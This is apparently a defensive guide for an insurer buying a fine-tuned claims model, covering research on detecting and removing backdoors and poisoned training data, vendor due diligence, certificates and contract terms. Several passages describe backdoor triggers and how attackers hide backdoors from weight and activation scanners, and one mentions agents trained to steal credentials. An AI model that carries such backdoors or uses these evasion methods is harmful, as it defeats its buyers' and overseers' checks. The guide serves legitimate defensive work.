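Reviewers can't find a trait passed on by subliminal learning by reading examples, because the data contains no mention of it. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method called STIFLE for discovering such a trait without knowing in advance what it is.

The method needs several datasets that one "teacher" model wrote for different tasks. The buyer fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each and records how the weights change. Learning to summarise news changes the weights differently from learning to solve sums, but the teacher's hidden trait should push them in much the same direction each time. STIFLE looks for the most consistent part of the change:

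$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight change, and $S$ measures how the changes vary between datasets. If the components vary independently, applying $S^{-1}$ divides each component's average by its variance. Suppose a trait contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to the weight changes from three datasets, while a useful skill contributes 2, 6 and 10. The skill's average contribution is six times larger, but dividing by the variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely in the trait's direction.

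Egan and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with ten tasks and 10,000 examples per task. The teacher had been told to love a particular animal. For each task, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine, then removed that direction from the model's weight change. In the main results, which cover owls and butterflies on five tasks, this removed the preference and preserved task performance. Pushing the weights much further along the same direction made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, which gives a buyer a way to identify the trait. Pushing them even further produced nonsense.

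The insurer couldn't use this method on its single delivery of claim files, because the method requires several varied datasets from the same teacher, and brokers may not know which model wrote their data. STIFLE also returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so the buyer has to amplify the result and judge it. The experiments covered only animal preferences in one model with small adapters. Egan and colleagues leave traits that appear only under a condition, such as backdoors, to future work.

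### Testing the model's behaviour

If the insurer has only a finished model, it can start by giving it claims and checking the recommendations. The arithmetic resembles that for reading examples. If a share $p$ of the test claims contains the trigger and the backdoor works with probability $a$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ tests is

$$1-(1-pa)^n$$

If the trigger is a garage that appears in 0.2% of claims and the backdoor works 90% of the time, the insurer needs about 1,660 test claims for a 95% chance of activating the backdoor at least once. Somebody then has to notice that the recommendation is wrong. If no test claim contains the trigger, the backdoor won't activate, and running more such tests doesn't help.

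Paired tests are more efficient because nobody has to know the right recommendation for a claim. The insurer changes a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the garage's name or the system date, and checks that the recommendation stays the same. Testing 2,000 garage names in 50 claims each would require 100,000 recommendations, which software can generate and compare. The insurer should run these tests in the program that claims handlers will use, because some backdoors activate in only one program.

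The tests should record actions as well as answers. Pallakonda and colleagues trained agents that stole credentials, and a tester who read only the agents' replies would have passed them.

The buyer of a hosted model can do little more than run such tests, even though Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the tests can miss a backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) argues that people who download open models are usually in much the same position, because they typically can't inspect the training data or compare the weights with the originals.

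### Searching for the trigger

A more systematic method is to try many possible triggers and look for one that changes the model's behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests this on about 800 purpose-built backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. It assumes the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

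The researchers' simplest search inserted each of about 24,000 random words and word pieces into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. A buyer's list might not contain it, and a complete search quickly becomes impossible as triggers get longer, since 24,000 entries already make 576 million ordered pairs. Three methods that tried to construct the trigger instead of choosing it from a list never found it.

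An attacker who wants the backdoor to work on real claims may choose a trigger that occurs in them, so the insurer can draw its list of triggers to test from the garages, car models, places and common phrases in its own files.

A strong result isn't proof of a backdoor. In one model that classified messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidate triggers changed the label. Hughes and colleagues discarded most such false positives, and kept nearly all the real triggers, by measuring how strongly each candidate disrupted the link between the feared behaviour and the model's weights. This method requires access to the weights.

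Triggers defined by meaning are harder to list but may be easier to set off by accident. When the team trained a backdoor on various ways of naming one American president, the names of other presidents activated it in up to 97% of tests. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such triggers from the model's internals, already knowing the planted action. This worked for toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

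Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual scores on ordinary benchmarks. Average accuracy on four of them stayed within about 2.5% of a clean fine-tune, but scores on TruthfulQA changed by up to 10%. These differences are a weak signal for the insurer because it usually has no clean fine-tune to compare with.

### What TrojAI achieved

Scanners look for a backdoor in the model itself, without relying on the buyer's test claims. The largest public effort to develop them was TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started in 2020. Research teams submitted scanners, and evaluators ran them on sets of clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report.

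The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best when the model is small and the defender has many known clean and backdoored models to learn from. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that would cause it. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

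Good results didn't always carry over to slightly different backdoors. In one round with language models, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The four leading detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.0, meaning they gave every backdoored model a higher suspicion score than every clean one. When the evaluators then tried them on 12 models with weaker backdoors, some results fell sharply, in the worst case to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In an earlier round, on question answering, the median detector's score fell by less than 0.05. An attacker who accepts a backdoor that works half the time may therefore be harder to catch, and a garage that submits hundreds of invoices could still profit from it.

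Clean models also caused false alarms. Some had learned shortcuts from honest data, such as associating cows with grass, and these "natural trojans" worked much like planted triggers. If most of the insurer's honest examples about a certain garage recommend payment, the model may learn to recommend payment whenever that garage appears, even though nobody poisoned the data. A scanner could be correct to flag the model, but the insurer would still have no grounds to accuse a supplier.

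Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but not simple, and call large language models an unsolved security problem. The programme did not cover reasoning models, agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test data than combining detectors from one team, which suggests a buyer should use more than one kind of scanner.

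### Scanners published in 2026

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Because backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples, the scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations under different settings. It then finds text that keeps recurring and treats pieces of it as possible triggers.

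The scanner then checks how the model responds to each piece. A real trigger tends to make the answer more predictable and unlike the normal one, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates with ordinary questions. Finding part of a trigger is often enough, because many backdoors respond to fragments.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed response (88%) and five of six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 21%, at the 95% confidence level. In the same tests on backdoored Llama models, the scanner detected 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, an earlier scanner that reconstructs the planted response instead of the trigger.

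Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence, and says it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The response "Pay, no inspection needed" is nearly fixed. But Hughes and colleagues note that the scanner relies on the trigger being a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, while a garage's name could appear anywhere in an invoice. The scanner also works only if the model has memorised the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation in their own backdoored model.

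If the insurer has the original base model, it can examine what the fine-tuning changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, found the main directions of change and translated each into a ranked list of words. The Watch the Weights monitor uses the same kind of directions to raise an alarm, whereas this method relies on a person reading the words. With the best translation method, a word naming the planted behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings, all based on one 4-billion-parameter model.

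The researchers knew which word to look for, so this score isn't a detection rate. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers, and two apparent detections also appeared in those. An attacker who expects the comparison can also hide the backdoor. Rearranging the network's internal units, or training only certain layers, hid it from the weight comparison. Penalising unusual behaviour on ordinary prompts during training hid it from methods that compare activations or outputs, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

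Another weights-only scan shows the same weakness more clearly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that the scan identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. When the attacker knew which layers were scanned, it found none of 16 backdoors. In half of those 16 cases, the attacker had only filled the scanned layers with random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

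Haselhorst and colleagues' method can use a trusted model from a different family. They train it to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compare the two models on other prompts. The trusted model has had no chance to learn the backdoor, so the two should differ most on prompts near the trigger. The researchers used these differences to rank 518 groups of prompts for each of eight backdoored models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random order. An attack designed to evade the method failed unless it also weakened the backdoor. However, the test prompts included a few groups chosen because they were close to the triggers. A person also still has to read the top-ranked prompts and judge whether the model has a backdoor.

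### Removing a backdoor nobody has identified

If a scan leaves the insurer suspicious but doesn't reveal the trigger, the insurer can plant its own backdoor and then train it away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this in August 2026 on Qwen3-8B agents that call software tools (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*).

In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting a known backdoor alone erased the original one. In the rest, the original survived at least partly, or its trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. The researchers then trained the model to behave normally when the known trigger was present. In 35 of the 40 runs they report in detail, this also reduced the original backdoor's attack success rate to below 5%.

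The triggers fell into general types, including places, languages and ranges of internet addresses. The original backdoor never persisted unchanged when the planted one had a different trigger of the same type, such as a second city, but it sometimes did when the triggers were of different types. If the insurer suspected a backdoor triggered by a garage name, it could therefore plant one triggered by a different garage name. However, the study did not test business names, and the real trigger might be of another type, such as a date.

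Backdoors were harder to remove from models that had several. When the researchers had installed two to four together, planting another erased only about 36% of the original backdoors. Even when they knew one of the original triggers and trained it away directly, 8 of the 60 results for the other backdoors stayed at or above a 5% success rate.

After the treatment, the model responded normally to the original trigger, but words associated with that trigger still appeared when the researchers translated the activity in its middle layers into text. The study doesn't establish whether later training could reconnect those words to the harmful action.

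Cutting parts out of the network is less promising. Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, the components that relate different parts of a text to each other. This lowered the success rate of backdoors that bypass safety training from 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general-knowledge test by about a quarter. When they removed 90% of the network's parts, backdoors that change the tone of answers became more active, rising from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while general-knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

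Reese and colleagues likewise describe complete removal as unsolved. The insurer also couldn't confirm that removal had worked, because it can't test a trigger it never found. It would be safer for the insurer to go back to a model from before the suspect training, provided it has one it trusts.

### A test plan for the insurer

The plan below runs from the cheapest check to the most expensive. The costs are rough estimates for 40,000 examples and one model.

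| Check | Cost | What a pass shows | What a pass doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare file hashes and scan for malware | Under an hour | The files match the supplier's list and contain no known malware | Anything about what the data teaches or the model has learned |
| Break the examples down by garage, source and labeller, and compare them with trusted assessments | One or two days | No large skew in those categories | That no trigger exists in a category the insurer didn't check |
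| Have several handlers read 1,470 random examples | 49 hours | Probably fewer than 80 poisoned examples of a kind that handlers always recognise | That subtle poison is absent; at 5% recognition, this sample has only a 14% chance of catching one of 80 |
| Run paired tests in the live program and record every action | One or two weeks | The details that the insurer changed didn't switch on a backdoor in those tests | How the model responds to untested phrases or combinations |
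| Run two different kinds of scanner and compare the weights with the base model | Specialist help and computing time | No sign of the kinds of backdoor those scanners can find | That the model is clean, especially if the attacker knew which scanners to expect |

A buyer of a hosted model can't do the last check and has to repeat the paired tests whenever the vendor might have changed the model. Confirmed poisoning in the data should stop the process before anyone pays for the later checks. An unexplained alarm from a scanner is weaker evidence, and the insurer should first try to reproduce the behaviour with real claims.

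## Vendor due diligence

Vendor due diligence examines the supplier and can identify who had the chance to change the data or the model before it arrived, which acceptance tests of the delivery can't do. It can't show that nobody used that chance. The insurer should do most of this work before signing, while the supplier still wants the sale, and repeat parts of it when the supplier changes its tools or subcontractors.

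### Official guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. The current version, from March 2026, also carries the names of agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* contains the same questions.

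The guidance gives a buyer one key question for each risk. For data poisoning, it is "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?", and a matching question covers models. The guidance also links each risk to codes in NIST's taxonomy of attacks, five for data poisoning and three for model poisoning. A buyer who quotes these codes makes it harder for a supplier to answer a question about backdoors by describing its accuracy checks.

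To guard against poisoning, the agency tells buyers to keep outside data on an isolated system until they have tested it, and to consider training several models on different parts of the data and comparing them. The insurer could train one trial model on the broker's examples and another on the labellers', then test both on the same claims. If the models disagreed about one garage, the insurer would know which supplier to question first. Agreement would prove less, because Clarke and colleagues created a backdoor that appeared only after they merged two batches.

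Other parts of the guidance are weaker. It treats inaccurate labelling as a quality problem, "not an intentional attack", and has no question about labellers who mislabel on purpose. It suggests fine-tuning a model or removing parts of it to reduce malicious changes, but in experiments by Boisvert and colleagues, backdoors survived fine-tuning on clean data. Much of the rest, such as checking a vendor's security and agreeing who is responsible for what, is general advice that would also apply to a payroll supplier.

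The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of AI data poisoning. The 2026 revision replaces the figure with "several organisations". The 25% figure is hard to interpret because companies can report only the poisoning they notice, and they may define poisoning differently. The 2025 version also cited surveys in which about 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak and 13% had reported breaches of their AI systems. None of these figures measures how many buyers check their suppliers for poisoning.

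### Questions for a data broker

| Question | Document or demonstration |
|---|---|
| Who created each example, and who has held it since? | A provenance record that names every seller |
| What did you delete, rewrite or add? | The filter settings, the deleted examples and the original wording of rewritten ones |
| Which examples did a language model write? | A column that marks them and names the model |
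| Who can change the merged file? | A list of people with write access and a log of their changes |
| Can you trace an example to its source? | A live trace of 30 examples that the insurer picks at random |

The live trace is the most useful of these because the broker can't prepare it in advance. The arithmetic is the same as for reading a sample. If a tenth of the file is untraceable, tracing 30 examples gives the insurer a 96% chance of finding at least one untraceable example, but the chance is only 26% if the share is 1%. The trace tests the broker's records, not the data itself, so a successful trace could still lead to a genuine claim file in which a handler had been favouring a garage for years.

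The insurer should not buy from a broker that can't say where a block of examples came from. A broker that has promised its sellers confidentiality can give each seller a code and show the names to an independent auditor. If the broker doesn't know the names, nobody will be able to investigate a problem later.

### Questions for a labelling firm

| Question | Document or demonstration |
|---|---|
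| How do you know who is using an account after sign-up? | Results of repeat identity checks, and the number of accounts closed |
| Do you keep the worker's identity with each label? | A sample file with a coded worker number, a time and every individual vote |
| How many people will work on this project, and who assigns their tasks? | The number of qualified workers and the assignment rule |
| Can we add our own test questions? | A trial batch with hidden tests on expensive decisions |
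| Which other firms will do some of the work? | A list of subcontractors and the tasks they handle |

A firm may advertise thousands of labellers, but the number qualified for this project determines how easily a group could win majority votes.

The insurer should not buy from a labelling firm that supplies only the final label for each item and keeps no record of which worker chose it. Without that record, the insurer can't tell whether one person made most of the odd decisions about one garage. The record can identify workers by coded numbers, so the firm doesn't have to reveal anyone's name unless the insurer finds something suspicious.

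The answer about identity checks needs interpretation. A firm that closed 500 accounts last year may have a serious fraud problem or a good detection system. If it closed none, it probably has not looked for fraud, given the trade in accounts that AlgorithmWatch's reporters found.

### Questions for a fine-tuning vendor

| Question | Document or demonstration |
|---|---|
| Which base model will you use, and where did you get it? | The developer's published hash beside the hash of the vendor's copy |
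| What will you add to our training data? | A complete list of the final mixture, with the added examples |
| Who can change the training code, the reward model and the saved weights? | Access lists and the change log from a recent project |
| Will you deliver the weights? | An adapter in its own file, separate from the base model |
| How will we know if you change a hosted model? | A version number with every answer, and an example of a past notice |

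The insurer should refuse a vendor that won't identify its base model or the data it adds. If a vendor regards its training mixture as a trade secret, as some do and may have good commercial reason to, an outside expert could examine it under a confidentiality agreement. The expert would need the actual examples, because a description such as "10,000 general instructions" could include 100 poisoned ones.

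The insurer can still buy from a vendor that refuses to deliver the weights, but it would then have to accept the limits of a hosted model. A vendor that answers every question may still be lying, and checks on the training run can confirm only some of its answers.

### Questions for data feeds and plug-ins

For a licensed feed, the insurer needs to know who can write to it and what happens after a mistake.

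| Question | Document or demonstration |
|---|---|
| Who can add or change a record? | The change history of 20 records that the insurer picks |
| Where do the prices come from? | A list of collectors, which the insurer can compare with those behind its other feeds |
| What do you check before publishing an unusual change? | The approval rule and some changes that it stopped |
| How do you correct a false record? | The notice that customers received after a past correction |

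If the licensor can't tell who changed a record, the insurer should use another feed. A licensor that claims never to have corrected anything is also a poor choice, since any large price list contains errors.

A plug-in calls for different questions, because it can act as well as supply information.

| Question | Document or demonstration |
|---|---|
| Did the company named on the plug-in publish it? | Confirmation from that company through its own website or support address |
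| Where does the code run, and can we read it? | The source code, and a way to match it to the installed file |
| What data and permissions does it need? | A trial with every other permission switched off |
| What can you change after we approve it? | A fixed version, and a list of any content the plug-in fetches from elsewhere |

The insurer should reject a plug-in if the company named on it doesn't recognise it, or if the supplier can change a remote tool without notice. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a software-security non-profit, recommends treating any agent component whose provenance can't be verified as untrusted. It also advises keeping a separate list of models, skills, tool servers and settings files for each agent, and blocking the agent from going live if its files don't match the list.

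### What hashes and signatures prove

A matching hash proves that two files are identical. A digital signature also links the file to a signer. The supplier signs the file's hash with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature with the supplier's public key. If the check succeeds, somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file.

A digital signature can reveal changes made to a file after it was signed, but not poisoning that happened earlier. Suppose a labeller adds 80 poisoned examples on Monday, the broker signs the finished file on Tuesday and the buyer checks the signature on Friday. The signature is valid because nobody has changed the file since Tuesday. If an intruder had added the examples on Wednesday instead, the check would have failed, unless the intruder had also stolen the broker's key and signed the file again.

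A signed model can still be vulnerable if the files it depends on are unsigned. OWASP notes that a model needs several other files to run, including settings, code and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The supplier has to sign all of them, as Arif and colleagues showed in an experiment with a tampered wrapper and settings file.

A single hash for a whole dataset shows that something changed but not what. A hash for each example lets the insurer find the altered ones. This becomes harder when a broker converts every example to a new format, because every hash then changes even if nobody has tampered with the data. The broker would have to record the old and new hash of each example, along with the program that converted it, so that an auditor could run the program again and look for results that don't match the recorded hashes.

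The insurer also can't use hashes of the delivered examples to check what a supplier left out. Hu, Koyejo and Potts made models more sycophantic just by selecting from existing data, and every example selected this way would still match its original. To check for this, the insurer also needs the list of deleted examples.

A provenance record covers more of an example's history than a signature does, but it relies on statements by the people who handled the data. OWASP warns that false or incomplete statements limit the record's value. If each company signs its own entry, the insurer at least knows who made a statement that later proves false. The insurer can also check some entries against evidence from outside the chain, for example by asking the claims-handling firm whether it licensed the files and how many it supplied.

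### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a structured list of the models, datasets, software and services in an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the components of ordinary programs. The March 2026 version of the Australian guidance includes an instruction, absent from the October version, for organisations to require both lists or equivalent documents.

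In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) suggested around 50 fields for such a list. Several could help against poisoning. One records where a dataset came from, how its makers collected, cleaned and labelled it and, for synthetic data, how they generated it. Others give the hash of each dataset and model, any datasets a dataset was derived from, and the model a fine-tuned model was based on.

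The list is most useful after somebody has found a problem. If a broker announces that a batch is poisoned, an insurer with complete lists can search for that batch's hash and identify every model trained on it. The lists can also show, before purchase, that two brokers are selling data from the same collector. They can't reveal poison that nobody has found yet. The working group states that such a list is not sufficient for security and must be combined with tools such as vulnerability scanners. But those scanners match software packages to published flaws, so they can't detect unreported poison in a private dataset.

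The fields also leave room for vague answers. A vendor could fill in the labelling field with "three people reviewed each item" and never name the labelling firm. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026) argues that the list cannot serve as a baseline because it is voluntary, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to complete consistently. Two widely used file formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can already describe models and datasets, and several companies sell tools that produce AIBOMs, but Friedman and Leiserson call practical use "nascent".

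Regulation may increase demand for these lists. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation on matters such as training data and its provenance, though it doesn't require an AIBOM. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that the G7 list could help companies meet some of their duties under the Act.

For now, a vendor can call almost any component list an AIBOM. The insurer should therefore specify the fields it wants, including the hash and source of every dataset, the parent model, every company that did any training or labelling, and any model that generated synthetic examples. It should also accept "unknown" as an answer, because a supplier under pressure to fill every field may guess, whereas the insurer can test more carefully where it knows information is missing.

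### What security certificates cover

Many suppliers will answer a security questionnaire by sending a certificate. The three most relevant to an AI supplier cover different things.

| Document | What the auditor examines | What it leaves open about poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | Controls over security and, if the supplier includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy | Whether the data or model contains poison |
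| ISO 27001 certificate | The company's system for managing information security | Whether that system covers training data and model weights, unless the stated scope includes them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company's system for managing its AI work | Whether the company can trace each example, since the standard mentions provenance only briefly |

Security audits of vendors can reduce the risk of data poisoning. Good access controls make it harder for an intruder to alter a dataset, and logs help an investigator find out who did. But a labeller who deliberately mislabels data already has permission to write labels, so a vendor can pass an audit of its access controls and still supply poisoned data.

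OWASP notes that ISO 27001 doesn't explicitly cover a company's model development environment, though the company can add training data and model parameters to the assets it protects. The related supplier controls in ISO 27002 don't cover data provenance either. The insurer should therefore check the scope of a vendor's certificate before relying on it. A labelling firm's certificate might cover its head office and payroll system but not its labelling platform.

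The insurer should ask for the full SOC 2 report and check the period, the systems covered, the exceptions the auditor found and any subcontractors left out. A Type 1 report describes controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. The category closest to the insurer's concern is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but suppliers can leave it out of the report.

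Some audit criteria address AI more directly. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, from Germany's federal cyber security office, covers data quality, data management, security and robustness through development, testing and operation. The insurer would learn more about how a vendor handles training data from an audit report against these criteria than from a general certificate, but the report still wouldn't certify that a particular model has no backdoor.

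### The dispute over Delve and LiteLLM

A certificate is only as reliable as the audit behind it. In March 2026, a pseudonymous client of Delve, a US start-up that sells compliance software, alleged that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The client also alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions in advance, for audit firms that approved them without proper checks, and that a new customer could publish a web page listing its security measures before doing any of the work.

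Delve denies the allegations. According to TechInformed, the company replied that it neither conducts audits nor issues fake reports, that only independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers may choose their own auditor. Delve then offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) quotes Delve's founders, who called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and said they contained fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

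LiteLLM, the open-source library through which attackers reached Mercor, had advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certification work. On 24 March, four days after Delve's first reply, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the break-in to a compromised security scanner in its release process. It said it had not pinned the scanner to a specific version and had stored long-lived release credentials where the attackers could use them.

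In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would seek new certification with independent auditors and Vanta, another compliance company. The announcement did not mention Delve. LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the new SOC 2 report is ready.

The public evidence doesn't support blaming the certification for the breach, despite the timing. A careful auditor might have questioned the stored credentials or the scanner, but attackers also break into companies with sound audits. The breach does show that the certificates gave buyers no protection during those 40 minutes. Pinning the version of LiteLLM would have kept out the malicious releases, whatever the quality of the audit.

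The accounting profession has a wider concern about automated audits. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a risk that audit firms produce identical reports, sample sizes and tests for different clients, though it doesn't name Delve. The AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, planned closer monitoring from June 2026. If a reviewer sees signs of trouble, the response may include comparing about five of the firm's SOC 2 engagements.

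If two of the insurer's suppliers used the same auditor, the insurer can compare their reports. Standard wording is normal, but the reports should not list the same risks and tests for a labelling platform and a price feed. The insurer can also ask the auditor directly whether a report is genuine.

### Suppliers behind the supplier

The attack on LiteLLM began with the security scanner Trivy. An AI developer that hired Mercor therefore also depended on LiteLLM and Trivy. A questionnaire about labelling would be unlikely to have mentioned a security scanner. HR Dive cites a report that Mercor was one of "thousands" of companies affected through LiteLLM.

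The insurer can't investigate every supplier at every level, but it can ask each direct supplier to list only the outside parties that can change the data, the training code, the weights or the instructions. The list would include a program with access to the release system, but not a company that supplies office furniture.

Comparing these lists can reveal concentration. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reports that Mercor's clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so trouble at one labelling firm could affect several leading developers at once. Nobody has reported altered labels in the Mercor case. Concentration also means that many customers may need a replacement at the same time. HR Dive cites a report that Meta paused its work with Mercor.

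Using several suppliers may not spread a buyer's risk if those suppliers share a platform. Suppose an insurer sends every comparison to three labelling firms and takes the majority answer. If two of the firms use the same outside platform, an intruder who can change labels there controls two of the three votes on every item. Each extra firm also gives more people access to the data, and smaller firms may keep worse records. An additional supplier helps most if it uses different workers and software.

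### Buyers without bargaining power

A small insurer can't make a large AI developer answer 20 questions or open its premises to an auditor, but it can choose between products based on what their makers publish. The Australian guidance advises buyers to look for models whose documentation lists data sources, known limitations and safety tests. This favours companies that write good documentation, which doesn't prove good security, but it at least gives the insurer a description to check the product against.

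A buyer can also send a few questions in writing and keep the replies. DeepDelver gives Delve's customers the same advice, because they allegedly received reassuring phone calls when they asked for facts. For a labelling firm, the most important question might be whether each label comes with a worker number, and for a fine-tuning vendor, which base model it uses. Written replies can later become promises in the contract, and a refusal to answer helps the buyer compare suppliers.

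Several small buyers could share an independent review. If a review of a labelling firm cost €40,000, twenty insurers could commission it for €2,000 each. The firm would answer one set of questions instead of twenty, which would give it a reason to cooperate. Each insurer would still have to check its own data, because the review would cover the firm's procedures and not every project.

The insurer can take some precautions without the supplier's cooperation. It can save the original delivery, record its hashes on arrival and keep each supplier's examples in a separate file until training. It can also have its own handlers write the examples for the most expensive decisions and buy only the routine ones. Writing 500 examples at two minutes each would take about 17 hours. A bought example could still plant a backdoor, but the insurer would have a trusted set for comparison.

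If a supplier doesn't answer any questions and there is no alternative, the insurer can limit what the product can do. An assistant that drafts letters for a handler to read can do less damage than one that approves payments, even if both use the same poorly documented model.

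## Contract terms and liability

A supplier's due diligence answers are easiest to enforce if the insurer writes them into the contract. A few contract terms make poisoning harder, but most determine who holds the evidence and who pays once someone finds the poisoning.

### Promises about data and people

The obvious term is a promise that the data contains no poison, but it is hard to enforce if the insurer has to prove that somebody altered the data on purpose. *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, by the UK law firm Penningtons, also counts accidental corruption as poisoning. That definition suits a contract because the insurer loses the same money whether or not the corruption was deliberate, though it would confuse a study of attackers.

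A supplier's promise about how it obtained data is easier to enforce than a promise about how the data will affect a model. If a broker promises that every example came from a listed source by a listed method, one example from anywhere else breaks the promise, whatever its effect on the model. The contract has to specify a remedy, such as a refund, because the buyer may not be able to show that the example caused it any loss.

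A limit on subcontracting stops a labelling firm from passing the work to a company the insurer has never checked. If the insurer allows subcontracting, the contract should make the firm impose the same duties on the subcontractor and stay liable for its work, since the insurer usually has no contract with the subcontractor. The volunteers who maintain a free software library won't accept such duties, so for those components the supplier can only promise to use a fixed version and review updates.

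If the contract requires labellers' identities to be rechecked during the project, a rented account is itself a breach. The insurer can then have that account's work redone without first finding a bad label in it.

### Records, notice and the right to test

Suppliers often delete raw data and individual votes when a project ends. A clause on records can prevent this and also settle what happens if the records are missing. A lawyer would have to fit this sample wording, and the two samples below, to the law that governs the contract:

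> For three years after final delivery, the Supplier shall keep every raw example, every later version of it and every individual label, with a coded identifier for the person who made it. If the Supplier cannot produce these records for a disputed example within ten working days, that example counts as defective unless the Supplier proves otherwise.

The second sentence matters more than the first because it stops a supplier from benefiting by losing its records. Privacy law may limit how long the firm can store workers' names, which is one reason to use codes instead.

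Notice of changes gives the insurer time to repeat its tests before a vendor replaces a hosted model or a plug-in developer releases a new version. The period for giving notice of an incident needs to start early. If it starts only when the supplier "confirms" an attack, a slow investigation can delay the notice for months.

> The Supplier shall give 30 days' written notice before changing the model, its training data or the version of any plug-in. It shall report any unexplained change to them within 72 hours of first suspecting it, whether or not it knows the cause.

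Urgent security fixes can't wait 30 days, so the insurer would probably have to accept same-day notice for them, with the right to go back to the old version.

Audit rights let the insurer inspect access logs and the final training mixture. The insurer should ask separately for permission to test the model, because some standard terms forbid customers from probing a model for weaknesses or reverse-engineering it, and searching for triggers could breach those terms.

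### Rejecting a batch

Labelling contracts commonly allow a small error rate. If the contract allows the labelling firm to get 2% of its 20,000 examples wrong, the firm can deliver 400 bad ones without breaching it. The 80 poisoned examples in the earlier calculations would be only 0.4% of the total. A percentage limit suits scattered mistakes, but here it would require the insurer to accept a delivery that could plant a backdoor.

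> If the Buyer finds a pattern of wrong or altered examples that the Supplier's records do not explain, and an independent expert confirms the pattern, the Buyer may reject the whole batch and recover its price, even after accepting it. No permitted error rate applies to such a pattern.

The independent expert protects the supplier. Honest claims from a region with expensive repairs can look suspicious, and without some check the insurer could use the clause to get out of a purchase it regretted.

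A refund doesn't repair the model, so the contract should also require the supplier to identify the affected examples, replace them and pay for the retraining. The fine-tuning vendor should promise to keep a copy of the model from before each batch, because otherwise there may be no earlier version to restore.

### Proving where the poison came from

Suppose the assistant has been live for a year, or 250 working days. The garage sent in 500 invoices, and on the assistant's recommendation the insurer paid 450 of them without an inspection. To recover its loss from the labelling firm, the insurer has to show that the data was poisoned, that the poison came from this firm and that the poisoning caused the loss. English and US civil courts generally ask whether each is more likely than not.

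The earlier comparison with its own handlers' decisions is evidence of the poisoning, since 60 of the 100 examples about this garage, instead of about 20, recommend payment without inspection. The firm may answer that this garage's invoices were unusually straightforward. Other handlers could test that by reassessing the original claim files, if somebody has kept them.

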